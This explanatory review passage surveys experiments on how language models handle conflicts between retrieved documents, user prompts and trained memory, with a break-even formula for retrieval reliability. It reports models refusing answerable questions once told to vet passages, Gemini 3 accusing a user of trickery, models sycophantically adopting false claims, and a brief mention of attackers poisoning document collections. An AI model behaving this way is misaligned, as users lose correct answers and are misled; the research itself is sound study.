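Facts that have changed since training are a harder test, but it is difficult to tell what a model has learned about them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, perhaps because they were trained in several stages. The cutoff dates that developers state are also unreliable. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model replied that it had no information about events from November 2023 onward. When the prompt gave that month as the model's cutoff, the model described a meeting between Joe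 Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November.

The most detailed recent test, *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), uses Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025. The reform merged 63 provinces into 34 and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321, so thousands of addresses changed at once. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province each place belongs to. When the question mentioned the reorganization, at least 20 models gave the new province for at least half of the affected places, which shows they had learned about the reform.

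When asked a plain question with no documents, 14 of the 20 models, including GPT-6, still answered from the old map by default, giving only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question often changed this, and six models then gave the new province every time. The date contained no information about provinces, so the new answer must already have been in the weights.

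Where the date appeared mattered a great deal. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When the models answered without reasoning through the question first, 10 of 12 gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Reasoning helped some models, but GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still gave only the old province in 70–78% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

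A model can therefore have the right date in its prompt and still give an outdated answer. This may be partly because the questions named districts that no longer exist, so they could be read as being about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the new local names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not, and still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

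A document that contains the new answer works much better than a date. Phan and Nguyen gave 12 models passages from after the reform, alone or with passages from before it. The table shows the share of answers that were out of date. The first column covers all 7,995 questions, and the others cover a smaller selection.

| Models | No passage | New passage | Old and new passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
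| Seven small models that had not learned of the reform | 49–53% | 2–19% | 14–30% |
| Five models that had | 8–47% | 0–0.8% | 0–5% |

When given only the new passage, the five models that had learned of the reform almost never gave an outdated answer. The small models also improved a lot, but adding an old passage reversed part of the gain, and labelling each passage with its date recovered at most 4 points. Results were worse when the old passage was a tidy statement generated from official tables and the new one was a Wikipedia excerpt, with the small models giving outdated answers 32–62% of the time, compared with 1–16% for the other five. Those five were also mostly larger and came from different developers, so their knowledge of the reform may not explain the difference.

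In RAG systems that use small models, outdated copies in the document collection may therefore be a bigger problem than outdated memory alone.

### News after the cutoff

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested whether models accept correct news about events they could not have learned about. They used 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, and had a language model write a short, true news passage for each. Without a passage, the six models, all now at least a year old, answered only 1.3–10.0% of the questions correctly. With one, they scored between 71.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 86.9% (GPT-5.1), even though Lai and Huang instructed them to give the answer they believed if the passage contradicted their knowledge. The models probably had few firm memories to give up, so the test mostly measures acceptance of news.

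In a November 2025 incident that seems to point the other way, Google's Gemini 3 kept insisting that the year was 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying the model a day before its release. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* attributes this to the model having no training data from 2025 and Karpathy having forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

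The story comes from Karpathy's own posts about one conversation. It shows that a leading model could reject correct evidence in its prompt, but not how often this happened. The case also differs from ordinary retrieval because the evidence came from a user who was arguing with the model, and screenshots are easy to fake. When similar information came through the search tool, the model accepted it.

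### How common prior bias is now

If a large recent model reads one short, relevant passage that states the right answer, it probably keeps a wrong remembered answer in at most a few percent of cases. Phan and Nguyen's results for five models suggest a rate below 1%, although most of their passages were generated from tables and were cleaner than real web pages. Text that supports the old answer raises the rate and affects small models more. A date alone is a weak correction because the model still has to work out which facts the date affects.

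*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) found that this last step fails for different reasons in small and larger models. Small models rarely detected the conflict. Larger models detected it but did not act on their own judgement of whether the fact changes over time. Larger models may therefore need more help replacing an outdated answer than noticing it.

Wording also has a large effect. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the phrasing of a conflict caused much of the variation in small open models, but could not identify which features of the phrasing were responsible. In *Task Matters* (2026), adding an explanation or repeating the information made open models rely more on the context. This greater reliance helps when the document is right and the task depends on it, but hurts when the task also requires knowledge from memory.

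Instructions to be careful can make a model refuse to answer despite having a correct document, even without any bias toward its remembered answer. A test that counts only how often the model repeats its remembered answer would miss these refusals. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to decline to answer if it was not. On news from after the training cutoff, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, and 290 previously correct answers became refusals. On older events, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and 97.5% of the correct answers it lost became refusals.

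## Experiments in which the document is wrong and memory is right

Models that readily accept a correct document also tend to accept a false one. In tests since 2024, models given false documents have abandoned from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the right answers they could give from memory. The rate varies with the model, the subject, the wording of the prompt and how believable the falsehood is.

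Researchers measure context bias directly by keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly from memory and counting how often a false document changes the answer.

### One altered fact in a real passage

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, dates, sports records, names and places. For each question, they took a real passage containing the right answer and altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names in three steps, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

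When memory was right and the passage was wrong, the models answered as follows:

| Model | Took the false answer | Kept the right answer | Gave another answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

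The paper's abstract gives the rate as over 60%, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 reached that. The paper also gives much lower figures for "context bias", such as 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus. These are half the rates in the table, apparently because Wu and colleagues averaged over all their cases, including the half in which the document was right and memory was wrong.

When the document was right and memory was wrong, the models gave the document's answer 79–90% of the time, well above their rates for false documents. Wu and colleagues found evidence for two possible explanations, that the alterations in the false documents looked suspicious and that the models' correct memories were firmer than their wrong ones.

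The standard prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved context to answer the question, which probably encouraged some of the switching. The researchers also planted far more errors than an ordinary search would return, so these rates don't predict how often a search tool misleads its users.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did worse in *Cited but Unused* (2026). It could supply the original value from memory for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage on 191 of them (87%).

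### Believable falsehoods and uncertain memories

In ClashEval, models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when an altered passage gave that dose, but kept 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 30% less often than GPT-4o.

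This protection is only partial. A model is most likely to reject errors a careful reader would also notice, but it accepts a dose one and a half times the correct one. In the olanzapine case, GPT-4o rejected the false passages but kept its own wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues also estimated a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its closed-book answer. In all six subject areas, the model followed the document less often when this average was higher. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% lowers the chance of following the document by 18 percentage points, so even a confident model often followed it.

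Lai and Huang found a similar pattern in newer models. For each question, they had a language model write a false news passage that matched the true one in style and approximate length. The prompt again allowed the models to overrule the passage, but GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 92.0% of events after its training cutoff, about which it had little memory, and 42.7% of events before it. For o4-mini, the rates were 80.5% and 33.9%.

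The rates for earlier events include questions that the models could not answer from memory, so they do not measure context bias alone. For some models, the counts allow a closer estimate. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer for 79.9% of all the earlier events and for 91.6% of the 1,076 it could not answer from memory, which implies a rate of about 63% for the 749 it could. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of the 1,825 questions from memory. Even if it adopted the false answer on all the others, it must also have done so on at least 26% of those 1,422.

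### A collection full of errors

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) asked which kinds of error in a document collection do the most damage. They started with the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, turned each question into a short reference article that names the correct option. It then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, with four kinds of damage at three levels of severity.

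Some damaged articles name a wrong option as the correct one. Others keep the right option but add a statement that a different one is correct. The rest keep the right option but either miscopy a number in it or add two or three off-topic sentences.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: with no documents, with clean articles only, with each of the twelve damaged versions, and with everything mixed together. Except in the test without documents, the system retrieved the five best-matching articles each time. The prompt did not encourage the models to distrust them. This is the accuracy, averaged over the three levels of severity:

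| Articles retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic text added | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Number miscopied | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradiction added | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
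| Wrong option named | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Clean articles, which named the right option, brought every model's score close to 100%. On a test with only clean articles, the five models would therefore have looked nearly equal. When the articles named a wrong option, the models' scores ranged from 27.2% to 74.7%.

These scores include questions the models could not answer from memory, but they still set a minimum for context bias. Qwen3-32B's score dropped from 83.1% to 29.9%, so the false articles made it lose at least 64% of its correct answers. The minimum is 40% for Claude Sonnet 4, about 35% for both DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and only 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

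Yang and colleagues conclude that closed-book accuracy does not predict resistance to false documents. In their main example, Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without documents and trailed it by 45 points with false ones. But the closed-book score for Opus 4.6 looks low, since the older Sonnet 4 scored 8 points higher. The researchers reached the models through different interfaces and scored the first A, B, C or D in each response, and either choice may have lowered Opus's score. If Opus could answer more questions from memory than its score suggests, the false articles also displaced more than 5% of its right answers. DeepSeek R1 also supports the conclusion, since it scored below Qwen3-32B without documents and about 20 points above it with false ones.

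Off-topic text lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on average. But the article still contained the right answer, so the models only had to skip a few sentences. That is much easier than handling a search that returns nothing useful, which made GPT-3 lose about two-thirds of its right answers on PopQA.

Severity mattered less than one would expect from ClashEval. When the article named a wrong option, scores differed by at most a few points between options easily confused with the right one and clearly worse ones, possibly because even the worse options on an exam are fairly believable, unlike ClashEval's "Blob Lawnface". When contradictions were added, moderate ones did the most harm to four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions, 55.7% with hedged ones and 56.1% with bold, unqualified ones. A language model assigned the levels and no person checked them,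 so this dip may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the moderate versions more than how contradictions affect models in general.

The whole collection has that weakness, because one model wrote all of it and two of the five tested models come from that model's developer. Yang and colleagues also based the documents on the test questions and used only multiple choice, so the right answer was always one of the four options shown to the model. The results are weaker evidence of how often a company's own search system will go wrong than of which errors do more harm.

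### Misleading posts and outdated advice

Real misinformation usually involves more than a single swapped fact. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, all rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts found by searching for those claims. Eight models judged each claim true or false, with prompts warning that the posts might be unrelated or wrong.

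All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none. With five posts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek R1 from 70.0% to 57.8%, while o4-mini fell by less than one percentage point. In one case, a model correctly accepted a claim about 2010, then rejected it because a post gave contrary information about the start of the Covid pandemic.

When the researchers supplied only misleading posts, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, which is worse than flipping a coin. This is partly because they labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so they had selected the posts for their effect on a language model. Accuracy also dropped with ordinary retrieval, which didn't select posts this way, but almost three-quarters of the posts were unrelated to the verdict, so distraction may have done as much harm as misinformation. Reddit is also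 a poor place to check political claims, and a search of the whole web would presumably have found better pages.

Zeng and colleagues gave 64 of the claims to four people. The two with little political knowledge did better with the posts, and the two experts did about equally well with and without them. Four people are too few to establish that humans are harder to mislead, but their results suggest that the task was possible.

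A document can also mislead because it is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The model was given one short statement of the old rule, and the results include only questions it had answered correctly without that statement.

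Under a neutral prompt, the old rule replaced 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers to the medical questions and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt said to follow the document if there was a conflict, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models did not reliably keep more of their right answers. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its right answers to the medical questions but only 17% of its right answers about software.

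GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without documents. When given documents that were wrong, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-5.5 was also instructed to follow the document, so the medical figure may be higher than it would be under a neutral prompt.

Putting dates on documents did little to prevent this in two studies. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 50 reversals by keeping the old document fixed and changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Phan and Nguyen likewise found that dating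 their passages on Vietnamese provinces helped little.

### False documents among true ones

A real search usually returns several pages, and true ones may offset a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered passage, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%, and Claude Opus 24%, down from 29%. However, adding four documents to a correct passage lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%.

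In RAGStress, about 79% of the articles retrieved from the mixed collection were damaged, yet all five models did far better with it than when every article named a wrong option. Many of the damaged articles still contained the right answer, which probably explains much of the difference. Two models, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B, still did worse with the mixed collection than with no documents.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the mixture directly. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly from memory and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then read three passages. The table shows the share of those right answers that it lost:

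| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the top row, GPT-4o lost more than a third of its right answers even with genuine Wikipedia passages, so three false passages account for only 19 points of the 56.8% loss. A keyword search chose the Wikipedia passages, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were incomplete or irrelevant. Studies that report only the loss with false documents may attribute errors to falsehood that any unhelpful passage would have caused.

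False passages did make the wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert rated the assertiveness of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). For both models, the average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with Wikipedia passages. For example, one model gave the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the brain from memory, but stated that there are 97 billion when given a false passage. These are one researcher's ratings of a few dozen answers, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

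Research agents, which run many searches to answer one question, can be misled by a single document. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one misleading document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. Among the models that did well without the misleading document, Gemini 3.5 Flash held up best, but scored only 26.0% with it. GPT-5.4 had retrieved the true answer in all 100 runs examined. It made an average of 4.5 searches with the misleading document and 7.1 without it, so it seems to have stopped looking once it had an answer. The conflict was mainly between documents, since nothing shows that the model could have answered from memory.

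Security research reviewed by Yang and colleagues has shown that an attacker who can add documents to a collection can also cause such errors on purpose.

### Whether the answer mentions the conflict

A wrong document does less harm if the model at least points out that it disagrees. Luo, Rath and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, using five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. For each question, a language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong option.

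Across the five models, most answers followed the false article. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Luo and colleagues also tested the same models on two older sets of conflicts, and the models rejected the false text most often in the set with openly counterfactual claims. This fits the finding in ClashEval that believable errors are harder to reject.

Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. The psychology articles misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. When models flagged the conflict, they usually kept the right answer, although Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B sometimes noted the problem and followed the article anyway. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so a user may never see the warning.

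Ahmed and colleagues also found that a model may recognize a bad document without rejecting it. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also mislabelled 39 current ones as superseded. When they told it in a separate prompt to follow the document, it still lost 35 of its 53 right answers.

Luo and colleagues then tested realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, in which the user unknowingly supplies one of the false articles. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 did the task more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

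## A calculation of how reliable retrieval must be to help

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and displaces some right ones, so whether it lowers the number of wrong answers depends on how often the documents are right. Four probabilities are enough for a rough estimate of the minimum:

- p is the chance that the model's memory holds the right answer.
- q is the chance that the document gives the right answer.
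- a is the chance that the model adopts a right document's answer when its memory is wrong.
- b is the chance that it loses a right answer when the document is wrong.

Retrieval gains an answer when memory is wrong, the document is right and the model follows it, which happens with probability (1−p)qa. It loses one with probability p(1−q)b. The change in accuracy is the difference:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,q\,a \;-\; p\,(1-q)\,b$$

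Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even point:

$$q^* = \frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)a}$$

Expressed as odds, q*/(1−q*) equals p/(1−p) multiplied by b/a. A model that followed right and wrong documents equally readily (a = b) would therefore need documents that are right as often as its memory is. If it follows right documents more readily than wrong ones, it can gain from documents somewhat less reliable than its memory.

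ClashEval, the test with altered facts in real passages, supplies values for a and b. When memory was wrong and the document right, GPT-4o took the document's answer 90.3% of the time. In the opposite case it lost 67.3% of its right answers, either to the document's false answer or to some other one. For Claude Opus, Wu and colleagues measured 90.1% and 41.5%. At p = 0.5, the break-even point for GPT-4o is 0.5 × 0.673 / (0.5 × 0.673 + 0.5 × 0.903), or about 0.43. The thresholds in this table, like those for RAGStress below, are this reference's own calculations from the published rates:

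| Questions memory gets right | Documents that must be right, GPT-4o | Documents that must be right, Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 43% | 32% |
| 70% | 63% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

The more a model knows, the more accurate its documents must be for retrieval to help. A model that already knows 90% of the answers (p = 0.9) has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one that retrieval could fix. With documents that are right 80% of the time, GPT-4o would gain 29 points if it knew half the answers but lose 5 points if it knew 90% of them.

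Retrieval from ordinary searches also tends to help less when the model already knows more. In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave two sizes of Qwen2.5 three retrieved passages per question. Over five sets of questions, retrieval raised average accuracy from 22.8% to 35.8% for the 7-billion-weight version, but only from 31.9% to 38.8% for the 72-billion-weight version. On one set, WebQuestions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 25.4% to 22.9%, though its score rose slightly on a measure that gives partial credit.

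Chen and colleagues also propose a simpler rule of retrieving only if the chance of finding a correct passage, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from it, exceeds p. This rule assumes that the model always answers wrongly when given a wrong document. GPT-4o kept about a third of its right answers when given one, so the rule would require better documents than GPT-4o needs.

### A check on RAGStress

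Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove a more general version of the formula, which needs only three accuracies. If a model scores G without documents, C with right ones and W with wrong ones, the break-even point is

$$q^* = \frac{G - W}{C - W}$$

This makes it possible to use RAGStress, the benchmark of deliberately damaged articles, by imagining a collection that gives some questions only clean articles and the rest only articles that name a wrong option. Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% with no articles, 100.0% with clean ones and 29.9% with false ones. Its break-even share is (83.1 − 29.9) / (100.0 − 29.9) = 53.2 / 70.1, or 76%. The same sum for all five models gives:

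| Model | Accuracy without documents | Share of questions that must get clean documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 16% |

Llama 3.1 8B has a low threshold because it gave few correct answers without retrieval, so false articles had few to change. Opus 4.6 has a low one because false articles seldom changed its answers. Because models differ so much in b, a model that is more accurate without retrieval doesn't always need better documents than a less accurate one.

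The threshold for Opus 4.6 is uncertain because its score without documents looks too low. If it could answer as many questions without documents as Sonnet 4 can, its threshold would be 48%.

Qwen3-32B and Sonnet 4 have the highest thresholds, and they are also the two models that did worse with Yang and colleagues' mixed collection than with no documents. That fits the calculation, but it's a weak test because each question came with five articles that could disagree.

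Extra documents can raise or lower the break-even point. In a separate ClashEval run, adding four related documents lowered GPT-4o's break-even point at p = 0.5 from 42% to 35%, because it adopted fewer false answers. For Claude Opus, the break-even point rose from 30% to 33%, because Opus also adopted fewer true answers.

### How far the assumptions hold

The four-probability formula assumes that a model that answers a question correctly without a document will still do so when given a correct one. We can check this with ClashEval's overall scores. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. Wrong answers that the document corrected account for 53.3% × 90.3%, or 48.1 points, of the 94.1. The other 46.0 points must come from questions it had already answered correctly, so it kept about 98% of those answers. The figure for Claude Opus is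 also about 98%.

A 2% loss hardly matters when a model's answers from memory are right half the time. But if the loss stayed at 2%, even perfect documents would cause more errors than they corrected once closed-book accuracy exceeded roughly 98%. With the four extra documents, only about 92% of Opus's right answers stayed right, which would lower that threshold to about 90%. A model that already answers nearly every question in a field correctly may therefore be more useful without search there, unless the user needs the sources.

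The formula also treats p and q as independent, which they usually aren't, because famous subjects have both more training text and better web pages. In the PopQA experiment with GPT-3, the retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 63% of the questions GPT-3 had got right from memory, but only 31% of those it had got wrong. If δ is the gap between those two rates, the change in accuracy falls by p(1−p)δ(a−b). With PopQA's gap of 32 points and p = 0.5, the break-even point rises from 43% to 45% for GPT-4o and from 32% to 37% for Claude Opus. These corrections are fairly small, but the gap could be much larger in other collections.

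The rates a and b also vary between questions. Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document less when they are more confident, so b should be lower for well-known facts. The threshold still rises, but less steeply. If b for GPT-4o were half as large at p = 0.9, its documents would still have to be right 77% of the time.

Kawada and Kellis measured the required reliability directly instead of assuming fixed rates, mostly on arithmetic. They first estimated how often a model solved each problem alone, then gave it a right or wrong answer from a tool or a user. In their example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. In all nine models of the main experiment, the required reliability rose steeply with the model's own success rate. A wrong answer close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76.3%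 to 22.4% on problems they usually solved.

The same source helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones, so no single policy for using it was ideal. But when a source was right 80% of the time, always consulting it was better than never consulting it in every model. On problems of middling difficulty, always consulting it was at most 9.5 points worse than choosing problem by problem, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points worse.

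The value of b also depends on whether the wrong answer is a mistake the model already tends to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted the wrong answer it most often gave on its own 65% of the time, but accepted a comparable wrong answer only 6% of the time. By analogy, a web page that repeats a popular misconception may do more damage than one with a random error, if the model partly learned the misconception in training. Nobody has shown this for retrieved pages in the same detail.

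The formula's most important assumption is probably that the model always answers. It measures accuracy, so it counts "I don't know" as a failure, although for someone worried about hallucination a refusal is much better than a false answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B false facts in 267 cases where it could answer correctly from memory. The model gave the right answer in only 11–13% of cases, which makes b nearly 0.9, but it gave a false answer in just 19.9% and declined to answer in the rest.

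Refusals can also change which system looks better. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial retrieval systems with a model that had no documents. Gemini's system was right 96.8% of the time and CustomGPT.ai's 86.6%. But CustomGPT.ai's system declined 11.1% of the questions, compared with 0.2% for Gemini's, so it gave slightly fewer wrong answers (2.3% against 3.0%). Without retrieval, about 56% of answers were wrong. The benefit of retrieval in that test was too large for any plausible treatment of refusals to reverse.

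### What an ideal reader would do

An ideal reader would have no break-even point, since it could ignore any document not worth following. Suppose it knows only p and q, and the two sources disagree. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document rather than memory is right are

$$\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

It should follow the document when q is greater than p and keep its own answer when q is smaller. Its accuracy is then whichever of p and q is larger. The table compares this reader with the two ClashEval models when memory is right half the time:

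| Documents that are right | Reader that knows only p and q | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 32% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 88% |

In the middle row, the real models do better than the simple Bayesian reader, so they must be using other clues, such as how plausible the document's answer is and how firm their own memory is. An ideal reader would use those clues and also account for how reliable the collection is. GPT-4o loses 18 points with poor documents because it lacks that information.

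The ideal reader would sometimes decline to answer. Suppose the model's memory and the document are each right 60% of the time, independently, and two wrong answers never match. When they disagree, each answer has a 37.5% chance of being right. Under a scoring rule that subtracts a point for a wrong answer, declining is better than giving either one.

Pham Van and Tran prove that this problem affects every method with a fixed way of choosing between document and memory. Such a method's average score is a straight line in q, running from its score on wrong documents to its score on right ones. The best achievable score is a curve that is never below any of those lines, and reaching it at every q requires an estimate of q. Their proof assumes that collections differ only in how many documents are right, not in what the wrong ones look like. A satirical article and an outdated official guideline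 mislead in different ways, so real collections will break this assumption to some extent.

Kawada and Kellis also compared real models with a Bayesian reader by estimating how much weight the models give their initial beliefs. Suppose only two answers are possible, the model starts out 90% sure of one, and a source that is right 80% of the time gives the other. The odds are 9 to 1 for memory and 4 to 1 for the source, so a Bayesian reader keeps its answer with 9 to 4 odds, or 69% confidence. A Bayesian reader gives its initial odds a weight of 1, but the nine models gave theirs between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, the 9 shrinks to 9^0.4, or 2.4, which is less than the source's 4, so the model switches to the source's answer.

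The weight was even lower, between 0.00 and 0.44, when the answer came as a tool's output, as search results usually do, rather than as a user's remark. But these were bare answers to problems a model can solve itself. A passage about a drug dose gives the model more content to evaluate, and the model is less able to check it by recomputing the answer.

### How far a document moves the answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure a document's influence by the change in the probabilities of all possible answers, which can be large even if the most likely answer stays the same. For a question x and a context c, the persuasion score is

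$$\psi(c, x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid c, x)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The persuasion score of a context is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without that context. It is zero if the context doesn't change those probabilities. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts, so it measures how easily text in general can sway the model on that question.

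Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, and short statements about 50 real and 50 invented subjects per topic. In the model they studied most closely, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). This supports the idea that b falls as familiarity rises, but not that familiarity alone predicts b well. Adding "definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions.

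Du and colleagues examined only next-token probabilities in small models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current search tools.

The persuasion score also has a more basic limitation for predicting whether retrieval helps, which is that it doesn't distinguish correcting the model from misleading it. If a false document lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 20%, and one wrong answer takes the rest, the score is about 1.36. The score is the same if a true document lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 90% to 20% and the right answer takes the rest. Pham Van and Tran found a similar problem with a related measure of disagreement. When Llama 3.1 8B read false facts, the measure averaged 0.375 if the model had known the right answer and 0.367 if it had not, so the size of the disagreement didn't indicate which source to believe.

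Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, added a direction by measuring how far the context moves a model towards a chosen target answer. In the simplest version, the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the target is the true answer, the average score over questions is the expected change in accuracy for a model that samples answers according to its probabilities. This calculation requires the true answers, so researchers can use the score to test a retrieval system on questions with known answers, but the system can't use it to decide which document to trust on a new question.

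## Experiments in which the user's own prompt is false

A user's prompt, like a retrieved page, can contradict what a model learned in training. Someone might ask why cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a question that assumes a false claim. A doctor might paste in a patient's notes that mention a disease that doesn't exist. Or a user might insist that knuckle cracking is harmful after the model has said it isn't. Models often go along with the falsehood in all of these cases, and in one experiment three models did so every time.

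A language model can go along with a false claim in the user's prompt for two reasons. It may lack the fact needed to spot the error, in which case a search could supply it. Or it may have learned the fact but still agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Search should help less with sycophancy, because the model already had the information it needed.

### An invented detail in a patient's case

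In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave language models 300 short patient cases written by doctors, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they presented the cases first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and as a pass if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or left it out.

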